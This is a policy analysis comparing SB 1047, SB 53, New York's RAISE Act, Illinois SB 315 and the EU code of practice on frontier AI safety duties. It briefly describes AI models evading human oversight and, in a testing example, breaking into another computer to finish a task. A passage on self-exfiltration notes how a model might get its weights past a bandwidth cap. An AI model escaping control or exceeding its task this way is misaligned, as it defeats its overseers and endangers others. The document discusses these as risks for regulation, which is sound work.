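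The committee also amended the bill to prohibit developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under the earlier text, developers were to "refrain" from such releases, which the committee feared might mean only that they should try to avoid them.

| | March 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models the developer judges safe in advance | Exempt from most safeguards | No exemption | No exemption |
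| What the protocol had to provide | An account of how it was adequate to prevent critical harms | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Protections that would satisfy reasonable care |
| Outside guidance | Developers must implement all "covered guidance", including industry best practices | Developers must consider guidance from standards bodies | Developers must consider guidance and industry best practices |
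| Outside audits | As appropriate | Certificate needed before release, from 2028 | Annual audit from 2026, but no certificate needed for release |

An amendment required developers only to consider relevant outside guidance, rather than implement all of it. This change got less attention than the exemption but mattered a great deal for the list. A duty to implement all relevant guidance would have let other organizations keep adding items to the list, and opponents complained that nobody could say which documents would count. After the change, developers could depart from the guidance, though they would have needed a good explanation if something went wrong.

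In August, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm.

A developer that runs the best available tests and gets inconclusive results may well have taken reasonable care in testing its model, because care depends on what the developer did. It may still be unable to give reasonable assurance that the model is safe, because assurance depends on how confident people can be about the model. thezvi, who supported the bill, described reasonable care as the more relaxed standard. The change from assurance to care was smaller than it appears, because the bill still banned releasing a model that posed an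 unreasonable risk. The developer with inconclusive tests would still have had to decide whether the remaining uncertainty was acceptable.

The August amendments also let developers begin training without naming specific tests, as long as they recorded those tests before release. The protocol still had to identify a testing procedure before training. Calvin acknowledged that testing is often iterative, so it may be impossible to specify every test at the start.

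### Anthropic's case for liability after harm

Many of the August changes followed proposals from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In a July 23 letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if the legislature rewrote much of it. The company objected to "pre-harm enforcement", its term for the state's power to penalize a developer for an inadequate protocol before any harm occurred.

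Anthropic proposed that every covered developer should have to publish a safety protocol, but that the state should not prescribe or enforce its contents. Before any harm, the state would mostly check that developers had adopted and followed a protocol and were honest about it. It could also step in when a catastrophe was imminent. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if a protocol that fell short of best practice had materially contributed to it, even if someone else had misused the model.

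The company mainly argued that nobody yet knew which safeguards worked. It said its leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy, and that applying it to a single product launch had exposed many ambiguities. It thought a state agency with no experience of building frontier models might choose the wrong measures and lock the industry into them, while liability would reward a developer for finding whatever prevented harm.

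This is a strong argument against detailed rules, and it is close to Schuett and colleagues' case for starting with principles. It is a weaker argument for waiting until after a catastrophe to judge whether a protocol was adequate. Anthropic saw an advantage in letting companies skeptical of catastrophic risk decline to guard against it "at their own peril", but most of the peril would fall on other people. A company that thinks a disaster is impossible won't be deterred by the prospect of paying for one, and a company that causes mass casualties may not have enough money to pay.

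Anthropic also asked for a clause making the quality of a company's protocol a factor in judging reasonable care, and the final bill included one. The June draft already would have required a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to write model jury instructions that took account of how rigorous a developer's protocol was, how it compared with those of other developers, and whether the developer had followed it. The August amendments dropped the agency and put a shorter set of considerations in the bill's text.

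Anthropic got some of its other requests. Developers could now face civil penalties for breaching the safety requirements only if the breach caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. But the bill kept the nine required contents and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, before any harm occurred.

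On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain of this. It now saw value in tying liability to the quality of a developer's protocol, because if developers only had to publish their protocols, they could declare very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval. It also thought prescriptive rules could make more sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two or three years.

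### Was the duty too vague, or the list too rigid?

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill on behalf of a coalition of trade associations and told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that its requirements were "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible". It worried that developers would be liable if they failed to foresee and block any harmful use of their models by others. The Senate Judiciary Committee, though broadly sympathetic to the bill, had warned in April that the word "reasonable" appeared in so many of the bill's definitions and standards that people might struggle to interpret them.

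Supporters replied that reasonable care is among the most familiar standards in law. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* pointed out that developers could already be liable under ordinary negligence law, and argued that the bill made this duty clearer. The four considerations support that argument to some extent, because a developer facing an ordinary negligence claim would not have known in advance that a court would compare its protocol with those of its rivals.

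But the reply does not fully answer the objection. Courts usually apply reasonable care after someone has been hurt, when they can examine one accident and the precautions that might have prevented it. SB 1047 would also have required auditors and executives to assess compliance every year, with no accident to examine. Anthropic raised this problem in August, noting that auditors would have to measure compliance with requirements that included reasonable care. It thought the state could solve this with well-defined auditing standards, but that poorly written ones might distract auditors from the most important safety questions.

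The complaint that the bill was too rigid was strongest against the early drafts. Before the August amendments, CalChamber called the requirements in the April version "confusing and infeasible", and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote on August 2 that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". Afterwards, House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who still opposed the bill, acknowledged that the amendments had added "flexibility and clarity".

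Supporters stressed how much discretion the list left to developers. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* noted that the bill did not prescribe a particular way to achieve good cybersecurity or carry out a shutdown. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, described the bill as a "light touch" measure that codified commitments the largest AI companies had already made voluntarily.

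But if companies already did what the list required, making it law might change little, just as Ontario's surgical checklist may have changed little because hospitals already took many of the steps. Anthropic answered that some developers had not adopted safety policies, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing in existing arrangements stopped a company from misleading the public about its policy or test results. The list would have affected those companies most.

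The two complaints also conflict, because one is an argument for rules and the other an argument for standards. SB 1047 mostly left the safeguards vague to keep them flexible, and reserved firm rules for publication, record-keeping and reporting. That was a reasonable choice while the science was immature, though it depended heavily on auditors and courts being able to tell good safety work from bad.

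### Did Newsom veto the bill because of its list?

Newsom's (2024) veto message is mostly about which models the bill covered. He objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, which might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions.

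He came closest to criticizing the list when he wrote that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, but his complaint was about where the standards applied. He did not name any of the safeguards, call any of them unworkable, or mention reasonable care. He did write that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences.

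His complaint about basic functions was partly right. A developer using a large model for a harmless purpose could have satisfied reasonable care with modest precautions, because the care required depends on the risk. But it would still have needed the audit, the annual statement and the rest of the paperwork. The limited duty exemption might have covered some of these models, but the Assembly committee had removed it in June.

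Newsom also wanted regulation to keep pace with the technology. The bill let a state agency update the computing thresholds from 2027, but not the $100 million cost threshold, so the agency could not have extended the bill to cheap models that proved dangerous. Newsom could have made the same argument against the bill's list of safeguards, but he did not. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi responded that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

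The veto is therefore poor evidence that the list was too rigid or the general duty too vague. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and industry experts to advise on how California should regulate frontier models.

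## What do SB 53 and later state laws require without a general duty?

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan. It doesn't require the plan to be good enough to prevent a catastrophe. New York and Illinois have since adopted laws built on the same ten topics. New York's legislature first passed a version with a general duty, then removed the duty.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as "a stricter version of the new law".

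SB 53 also covers a narrower set of dangers than SB 1047. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires a catastrophic risk to involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The $500 million hospital attack in the earlier example, which SB 1047 would have covered, would fall outside this definition because the damage is too small and a customer who directs the attack closely is providing human oversight.

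### Ten topics

Under section 22757.12(a), a large frontier developer's safety framework must describe how the developer approaches:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices
2. defining and assessing thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments, and the adequacy of the mitigations, when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
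5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations
6. revisiting and updating the framework
7. securing unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification or transfer
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. setting up internal governance to make sure the company carries out these processes
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

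Suppose two developers are writing about the seventh topic, the security of their weights. The first writes that it keeps its weights on isolated servers, that no employee can copy them alone, and that twice a year an outside team tries to steal them. The second writes that it protects its weights with the measures it considers suitable. Both have described their approach. The statute does not require isolated servers or practice attacks, and it does not specify which attackers the weights must be safe from. SB 1047 left those details open too, but it required "appropriate" protections, so a court could have found the second developer's measures inadequate.

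SB 53 probably sets some limit on how little a developer can write. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A document stating that the company does almost nothing, like the one Americans for Responsible Innovation imagine, arguably contains no such protocols. The Attorney General could claim that the company had failed to publish a compliant document, and section 5(b), which requires courts to interpret the act liberally in favor of its purposes, would support that claim. But the argument works only against a nearly empty framework, because a framework with weak protocols still contains protocols.

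An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and to undergo annual independent audits from 2030, according to the bill history in the news organization CalMatters' legislation tracker (*SB 53*, 2025). The enacted law includes neither requirement.

### What happens to a developer that breaks its promises?

SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so the first developer violates the law when it cancels the practice attacks to save money without changing its framework. The state doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed or that the attacks were a worthwhile precaution.

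The ban on materially false or misleading statements covers any frontier developer's statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also covers a large developer's statements about following its framework. The ban has an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If a normally reliable engineer wrongly tells an executive that a test took place, and she announces it, the exception may protect the company.

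However, the exception applies only to statements. If the company promised the test in its framework, it has still failed to comply with that framework, and its honesty is no defense, though it might reduce the penalty.

The penalty under SB 53 depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, and only large frontier developers have to pay it. A smaller frontier developer that misleads the public still breaks the law but doesn't face this penalty.

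The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. If a developer promised to monitor accounts for signs that customers are building weapons, then secretly stopped to save $2 million a year, it would face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking the promise. Claiming to still be monitoring accounts could be a second violation, which would raise the maximum to $2 million, the same as one year's savings. The Attorney General might argue that every month without monitoring is a separate violation, but the statute doesn't explain how to count violations.

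Some of SB 53's other duties give the developer less discretion. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators before or when it releases a new model. It must also, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

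These deadlines are easy to check, but the definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If spies copied a developer's most dangerous model but had not yet hurt anyone with it, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition.

### What is left of a wider duty?

Finding (p) of SB 53 refers to developers "taking due care" and ties that care to the scale of the foreseeable risks, much as the Hand formula for negligence does. But the penalty section lists only four violations: failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the developer's own framework. Because carelessness is not a violation, a developer can recklessly release a dangerous model and still comply with SB 53 if its framework was permissive enough.

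The cumulative clause in section 5(c) of SB 53, like SB 1047's, leaves ordinary negligence claims intact. SB 53's list is therefore a minimum, but the general duty of care comes from outside the statute. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have enforced a duty of reasonable care directly. SB 53 leaves enforcing the duty mostly to injured people and their lawyers, who can usually act only after the harm.

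Cities and counties cannot add their own general duty for frontier developers, because Section 5(f) of SB 53 overrides any local law adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how those developers manage catastrophic risk.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions extend beyond the framework. They protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if their employer has broken no rule. But if an engineer warned the Attorney General that a model was about to cause a disaster, the Attorney General could not seek a penalty under SB 53 unless the company had also committed one of the four violations.

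Two provisions of SB 53 deem a developer to be in compliance, but neither protects it from a negligence claim. Section 22757.12(c)(3) affects only where the required information about a new model appears, allowing a developer to publish it inside a longer document, such as the system card that companies often release with a model.

Section 22757.13(i) gives a safe harbor to developers that follow a designated federal scheme for incident reporting. The scheme's standards must be at least substantially equivalent to California's, and a developer violates California law if it declares that it will follow the scheme and then fails to. A developer using the safe harbor must still follow its own safety framework and tell the truth about it.

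### Does SB 53 reward vague promises?

A developer that must keep its commitments has a reason to choose ones that are easy to keep. Suppose a framework contains 40 precise commitments and the developer, despite an honest effort, breaks two of them each year, risking up to $2 million in penalties. If it replaced all 40 with assurances that it will take whatever measures it considers suitable, it would face almost no risk of penalties, and its models would be no safer. The limits of the good-faith exception strengthen this incentive, because a developer can still break a precise commitment through an honest mistake.

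The same problem affects decisions about which safeguards to try. A company unsure whether it can make a new monitoring system work might build it without mentioning it in the framework. The public would benefit from the system while it lasted, but the state could not penalize the company for abandoning it.

Supporters of publication can reply that a vague framework embarrasses the company that publishes it. In SB 53, the legislature found that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", and that although the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, some companies' reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient. A fixed list of topics makes omissions easier to spot. If one company explains in three pages how it supervises the models its own engineers use, and another gives the subject two sentences, customers, journalists and legislators can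 ask the second company why. Before SB 53, the second company could have left the subject out.

Comparison works less well when the differences are technical. SB 53 sets no common scale for risk thresholds, so a "high" risk at one company may be a "medium" risk at another. Developers can also redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Most of the people a catastrophe would harm are also not customers, so they could not respond to a comparison by switching to another developer.

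The low penalties weaken the incentive to be vague, because a company with billions of dollars in revenue won't rewrite its safety plan just to save $2 million. It may worry more about news reports that it broke its own safety rules. Those reports would do more damage to a company with precise rules, so the publicity that discourages thin frameworks also discourages firm commitments. A natural response would be to write a long framework that covers every topic but makes few promises an outsider could test.

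### How New York removed its general duty

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom described the law in his signing statement as a blueprint for other states. New York's legislature had already passed a bill much closer to SB 1047.

As passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, required large developers to publish a safety protocol and record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. They also had to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a model. A separate provision banned deployment that would create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, caused in certain ways.

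New York, like SB 1047, combined a list with a general duty and a ban. The ban may have covered some models that a company used only internally, because "deploy" included using a model for purposes other than training, development, evaluation or legal compliance.

The text also limited developers' responsibility for other people's misuse of their models. Harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. These tests resemble those in negligence law and partly address CalChamber's complaint about liability for misuse by others under SB 1047.

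Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature would make the following year. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that she signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. It replaced the original article with one that is based largely on SB 53 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendment, published by the New York State Senate (2026), omits the duty to implement appropriate safeguards and the ban on unreasonably risky deployment. It repeats California's finding about due care and has its own cumulative clause.

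MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that several important provisions of the original RAISE Act survived, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The amendment also improves on California's wording by requiring a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten topics, where SB 53 requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A developer that had suitable protections for its weights but didn't specify them would have trouble meeting New York's standard. It could still choose weak protections, as long as it described them in detail.

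A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules to implement the act. It could presumably define how much detail is enough, and it may consider further reporting and publication requirements. The state can therefore turn a loose standard into firmer rules as it learns more, an approach Schuett and colleagues recommend. But the powers the act spells out concern information, and nothing in the act clearly allows the office to order a developer to adopt a particular safeguard.

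From 2027, New York's amended act prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement that identifies its owners, offices and contacts. The penalty is $1,000 a day. The original act would have kept dangerous models off the market, whereas this prohibition depends on whether the developer has filed the statement.

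| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as first passed | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General duty to implement safeguards | No | Yes, "appropriate safeguards" | No | No |
| Ban on deploying an unreasonably risky model | No | Yes | No | No |
| What the developer's plan must contain | How it "approaches" ten topics | Reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce risk, and a detailed testing procedure | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten topics | How it "approaches" the same ten topics |
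| Annual independent audit | No | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Illinois was the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers have until January 1, 2028, to meet its framework and audit requirements.

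Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have together created a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states. A developer that publishes one framework for the whole country will have to satisfy the most demanding wording, so New York's "in detail" requirement could also improve the framework that people in California and Illinois read.

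Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move away from relying only on developers' own documents and self-reported compliance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text, requires that the auditor have access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework section, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

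Auditing is a good remedy for the kind of box-ticking seen in the Copenhagen operating room. An auditor can find out whether the first developer's servers are really isolated and whether the practice attacks took place. But the auditor checks compliance with the section, which doesn't require strong safeguards. For the second developer, the auditor can do little more than confirm that the company used the measures it considered suitable. Both developers could receive clean reports, although one is much easier to steal from.

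Audits may also make vague promises more attractive. If the chance that the state learns of a broken promise rises from 10% to 80%, the maximum expected penalty for a first violation rises from $100,000 to $800,000. A developer can avoid the penalty by keeping its promises or by making fewer specific ones.

The assessment of internal controls might limit this problem. It must cover whether the developer has appointed senior staff to implement its framework and given them enough authority. An auditor could report that the head of safety has no power to delay a release, even if the framework never promised that power. The company's own account might have left this out.

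Illinois auditors will also have an easier job than auditors would have had under SB 1047, who would have had to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Checking whether a company followed its own plan takes less judgment, so the results should be more consistent, but only because the auditors are checking something less important.

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the act prohibits payments that depend on the audit's results, but it doesn't stop a developer from hiring a more agreeable auditor the following year.

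Illinois also has a wider safe harbor than California. To the extent that a developer meets a designated federal standard, it can be deemed in compliance with the whole act, including the framework and audit duties. But the federal standard must meet stricter conditions than in California. Besides requiring equivalent incident reporting, it must address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways and require audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. Like California and New York, Illinois has a cumulative clause, so meeting the federal standard would not by itself defeat a negligence claim.

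### California's rules for auditors

California enacted AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, anyone who sells or conducts an audit covered by the law must first register. People will be able to report registered auditors for misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the Attorney General.

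AB 1405 regulates auditors but does not add an audit requirement to SB 53. Newsom signed AB 1405 alongside SB 813, which the journalist Richard Ramos describes as a framework for independent audits that check whether AI systems comply with state law.

The auditor independence rules loosened as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit. It also prohibits an audit if the auditor has an interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" independence or objectivity.

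The legislature replaced a rule with a standard. The new wording can cover conflicts that the 12-month limits would have missed, such as an auditor whose spouse works for the developer. But an auditor who hopes to work for the developer next year no longer faces a fixed waiting period, and the state may struggle to prove that this hope affected the audit.

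## How does the EU code tie its measures to the duties in the AI Act?

The European Union put its general duties for AI developers in the AI Act and most of its safeguard list in a voluntary code of practice. Developers can use the code to show that they have met the duties, but following every measure in it does not guarantee that the regulator will agree.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 55(1) of the Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning roughly that they are among the most capable models and could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the amendments of July 2026. Under Article 55(1), the provider of such a model must:

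- evaluate it with standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks from its development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on.

Article 55's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is broad enough to work as a general duty. It names no particular measures, and it doesn't specify how much risk may remain after mitigation, even in terms as vague as SB 1047's "unreasonable".

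Article 56 requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to encourage codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 deals mainly with documentation and copyright. The Commission must publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. If the AI Office finds the code inadequate, the Commission can impose common rules instead.

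The 2024 wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, also let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the Union. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 56* omits that power.

### Three kinds of list

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. The chapter has ten commitments, each divided into measures, and four appendices. Some of its lists leave developers more freedom than others.

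Measure 5.1 requires "appropriate" safety mitigations and gives eight examples, such as filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, and limiting early access to vetted users. A developer could use none of the eight and still satisfy the measure. However, the mitigations must be robust enough against attempts to break them, because the measure lists this robustness after the word "including", which the code's glossary defines as introducing a required minimum.

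Appendix 4 lists 25 security objectives and a default way of achieving each. For example, the developer must prevent unauthorized access to its network, and the default is strong access management with multi-factor authentication and several other named controls. Measure 6.2 is an *equivalence clause*, which lets a developer replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

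Appendix 1.4 is compulsory. It names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A developer may conclude that one of the four listed systemic risks is low for its model, but it must still analyse that risk. It must also look for other systemic risks, so the four are a minimum.

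The developer from the earlier examples, which did not monitor customer accounts, would probably struggle to comply with this code. Monitoring is only an example in Measure 5.1, so leaving it out is not automatically a failure, but the developer would have to assess the risk of cyberattacks and explain why its other mitigations were enough. Measure 3.5 also requires appropriate monitoring of a model after release. Developers must take into account a list of methods that includes collecting information about customers who break the rules of use, so a developer that collected no such information would need a good reason.

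### How a developer replaces a listed measure

One objective in Appendix 4.4 is to reduce the risk of *self-exfiltration*, in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's secure storage. The default measure is to limit what the model can reach by running it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment such as a virtual machine.

A developer whose models write and run code across many internal systems might decide that strict sandboxes would make this work impossible. It could instead cap all outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights at 100 kilobytes per second and set an alarm for unusual transfers. Copying out one terabyte of weights would then take about 116 days, which would give the security team plenty of time to notice.

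Measure 6.2 permits this if the cap achieves the objective. The developer must then defend its choice in the Model Report it gives the AI Office when it releases a model. Measure 7.3 requires the report to describe all the security measures and justify how each replacement achieves the objective of the measure it replaced. The AI Office might ask whether the model could compress its weights, or send them out in pieces through servers that the cap does not cover.

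The objective is only to *reduce* the risk, and a cap of almost any size would do that. The code partly makes up for this by also requiring each developer to set and meet a Security Goal, which states which attackers its measures are meant to stop. These must include insiders, such as disgruntled employees and models trying to escape, and outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against internal and external parties, but doesn't specify how capable an attacker those protections must withstand.

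The bandwidth cap also shows a limit of equivalence clauses. A sandbox keeps the weights in, and it can also stop a model from attacking other people's computers. The cap does very little about such attacks, because they require sending far less data than stealing a terabyte of weights. It could therefore meet the written objective as well as a sandbox does and still leave the public less safe. The developer would have to address the lost protection in its assessments of cyberattacks and loss of control, and a hurried developer might not notice that the protection was gone.

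SB 1047 had no clause like this for individual items, although it let developers decide how to satisfy most of them. Under the EU approach, smaller or less experienced companies can copy a concrete default, and companies that depart from it have to explain why. This seems good for security, where the defaults are mostly well-tested practices such as encryption and software updates. There would be less reason to trust a default for detecting deception by a model, for example.

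### Provisions aimed at box-ticking

Several of the code's provisions make it harder to satisfy the wording of a measure without doing useful work.

Developers must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to evaluate models, work out how harm could occur, and estimate its probability and severity. The glossary defines state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the best practice that developers already accept. This standard addresses the problem of outdated items, because a developer could not keep using an old pathogen quiz once researchers had built better tests.

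Developers face uncertainty because experts disagree about which methods are at the forefront, and a developer may learn only afterwards that the AI Office preferred a different one. If developers rely on a method to show that they followed the chapter, the code requires them to keep a record of why they chose it. The developer and the AI Office can then debate those specific reasons if they disagree.

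Recital (i) requires every commitment to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, an approach lawyers call *purposive interpretation*. This would matter for a provision such as Appendix 3.5, which requires independent outside evaluators but excuses a developer that searches early for qualified ones and fails to find any. The code's example of a search is a public call for applicants that stays open for 20 business days. A developer might post its call where few evaluators would see it, offer poor terms, and report that nobody suitable had applied. This would match the example, but a reader who considered the purpose of the search would conclude that the developer had not really searched.

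Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behavior instead of checking for something specific, such as whether a model refuses to write malware on request. A tester might give the model a long assignment and discover that it breaks into another computer to finish sooner, a behavior the tester could not have found on a list of things to check.

A developer could still call an afternoon of casual experiments open-ended testing. The code makes this less likely by describing the people and time that evaluations need. It gives three years of relevant work experience as one sign of a qualified evaluator, and at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for most evaluations. The Model Report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

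Those samples let the AI Office examine part of the work itself, which the Copenhagen researchers could do only by recording operations. But the developer draws the samples, so the AI Office has to trust that they are random or request enough of them to check.

Commitment 4, the most ambitious of these provisions, requires a signatory to decide whether the systemic risks from a model are acceptable. The signatory may develop, release or use the model only if they are. Otherwise, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add mitigations, and assess the risks again. A developer that has completed every test and installed every default safeguard therefore still cannot proceed if the remaining risk is too great by its own criteria. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, but doesn't require it to withhold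 the model if the results are bad.

### Can a developer choose criteria it will always pass?

Under Commitment 4, each developer writes its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, which is an obvious weakness. Measure 4.1 requires the developer to define risk tiers based on what a model can do, and to explain how it uses them to make that decision.

Suppose a developer tests its models on a set of difficult hacking tasks and decides that a model that completes at least 50% of them reaches the dangerous tier and needs much stronger safeguards. A new model completes 46%. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the possibility that the tests missed some of the model's abilities. If the developer thinks the model's score could be ten percentage points too low, it should treat the model as having reached the tier.

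But the developer might have set the threshold at 90% from the start. Its model would then have been far below it, with or without a margin.

The code does limit a developer's choice of risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and "appropriate", and for the four risks in Appendix 1.4 the developer cannot substitute a vaguer criterion. The developer must justify how its tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable. It must also forecast in its safety framework when a model will exceed the highest tier that its existing models have reached, which makes it harder to raise a threshold quietly just before a model gets there. The developer must explain each change to the framework in a changelog and give the AI Office the unredacted text.

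The code does not set an acceptable level of risk. Suppose two developers each estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that their model will help someone kill 10,000 people, an average of ten deaths a year. If one considers this acceptable and the other does not, the code provides no figure for deciding which is wrong. It also allows estimates in words, so a developer can call the risk "moderate" and define moderate risks as acceptable. The requirement to justify the criteria is partly circular, because the developer must show that the criteria keep risk acceptable, and those same criteria define what is acceptable.

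The AI Office is the main check on the risk thresholds that developers set for themselves. It can compare the thresholds of all the signatories, which neither the public nor the companies can fully do, and ask why one developer's threshold is so much higher than the others'. It can also rely on Article 55, because the statutory duty to assess and mitigate risk does not depend on what any developer considers acceptable. If every company chose lax thresholds, comparing them would reveal little, and the AI Office would have to argue from the duty alone.

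The EU's approach is therefore stronger than California's, under which a developer must follow its own framework but no official can challenge that framework for being too permissive. On paper, it is weaker than SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, because a court would have applied that test itself.

### What following the code buys

The code's opening section says that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Under Article 55(2), developers may "rely on" a code to show that they comply until the EU publishes a *harmonized standard*, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following such a standard brings a *presumption of conformity*, meaning the regulator starts by assuming that the developer has met the duties the standard covers.

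Under the Act, only harmonized standards and common specifications bring a presumption of conformity, although CSET attributes that effect to the code. The Commission can adopt common specifications if the standards bodies fail to produce standards. The Act does not require developers to sign the code, but a developer that uses neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

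| What the developer follows | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| The code of practice | It can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the code is not conclusive |
| A harmonized standard | The regulator presumes compliance with the duties that the standard covers |
| Its own methods | It must show that they are adequate, and the Commission assesses them |

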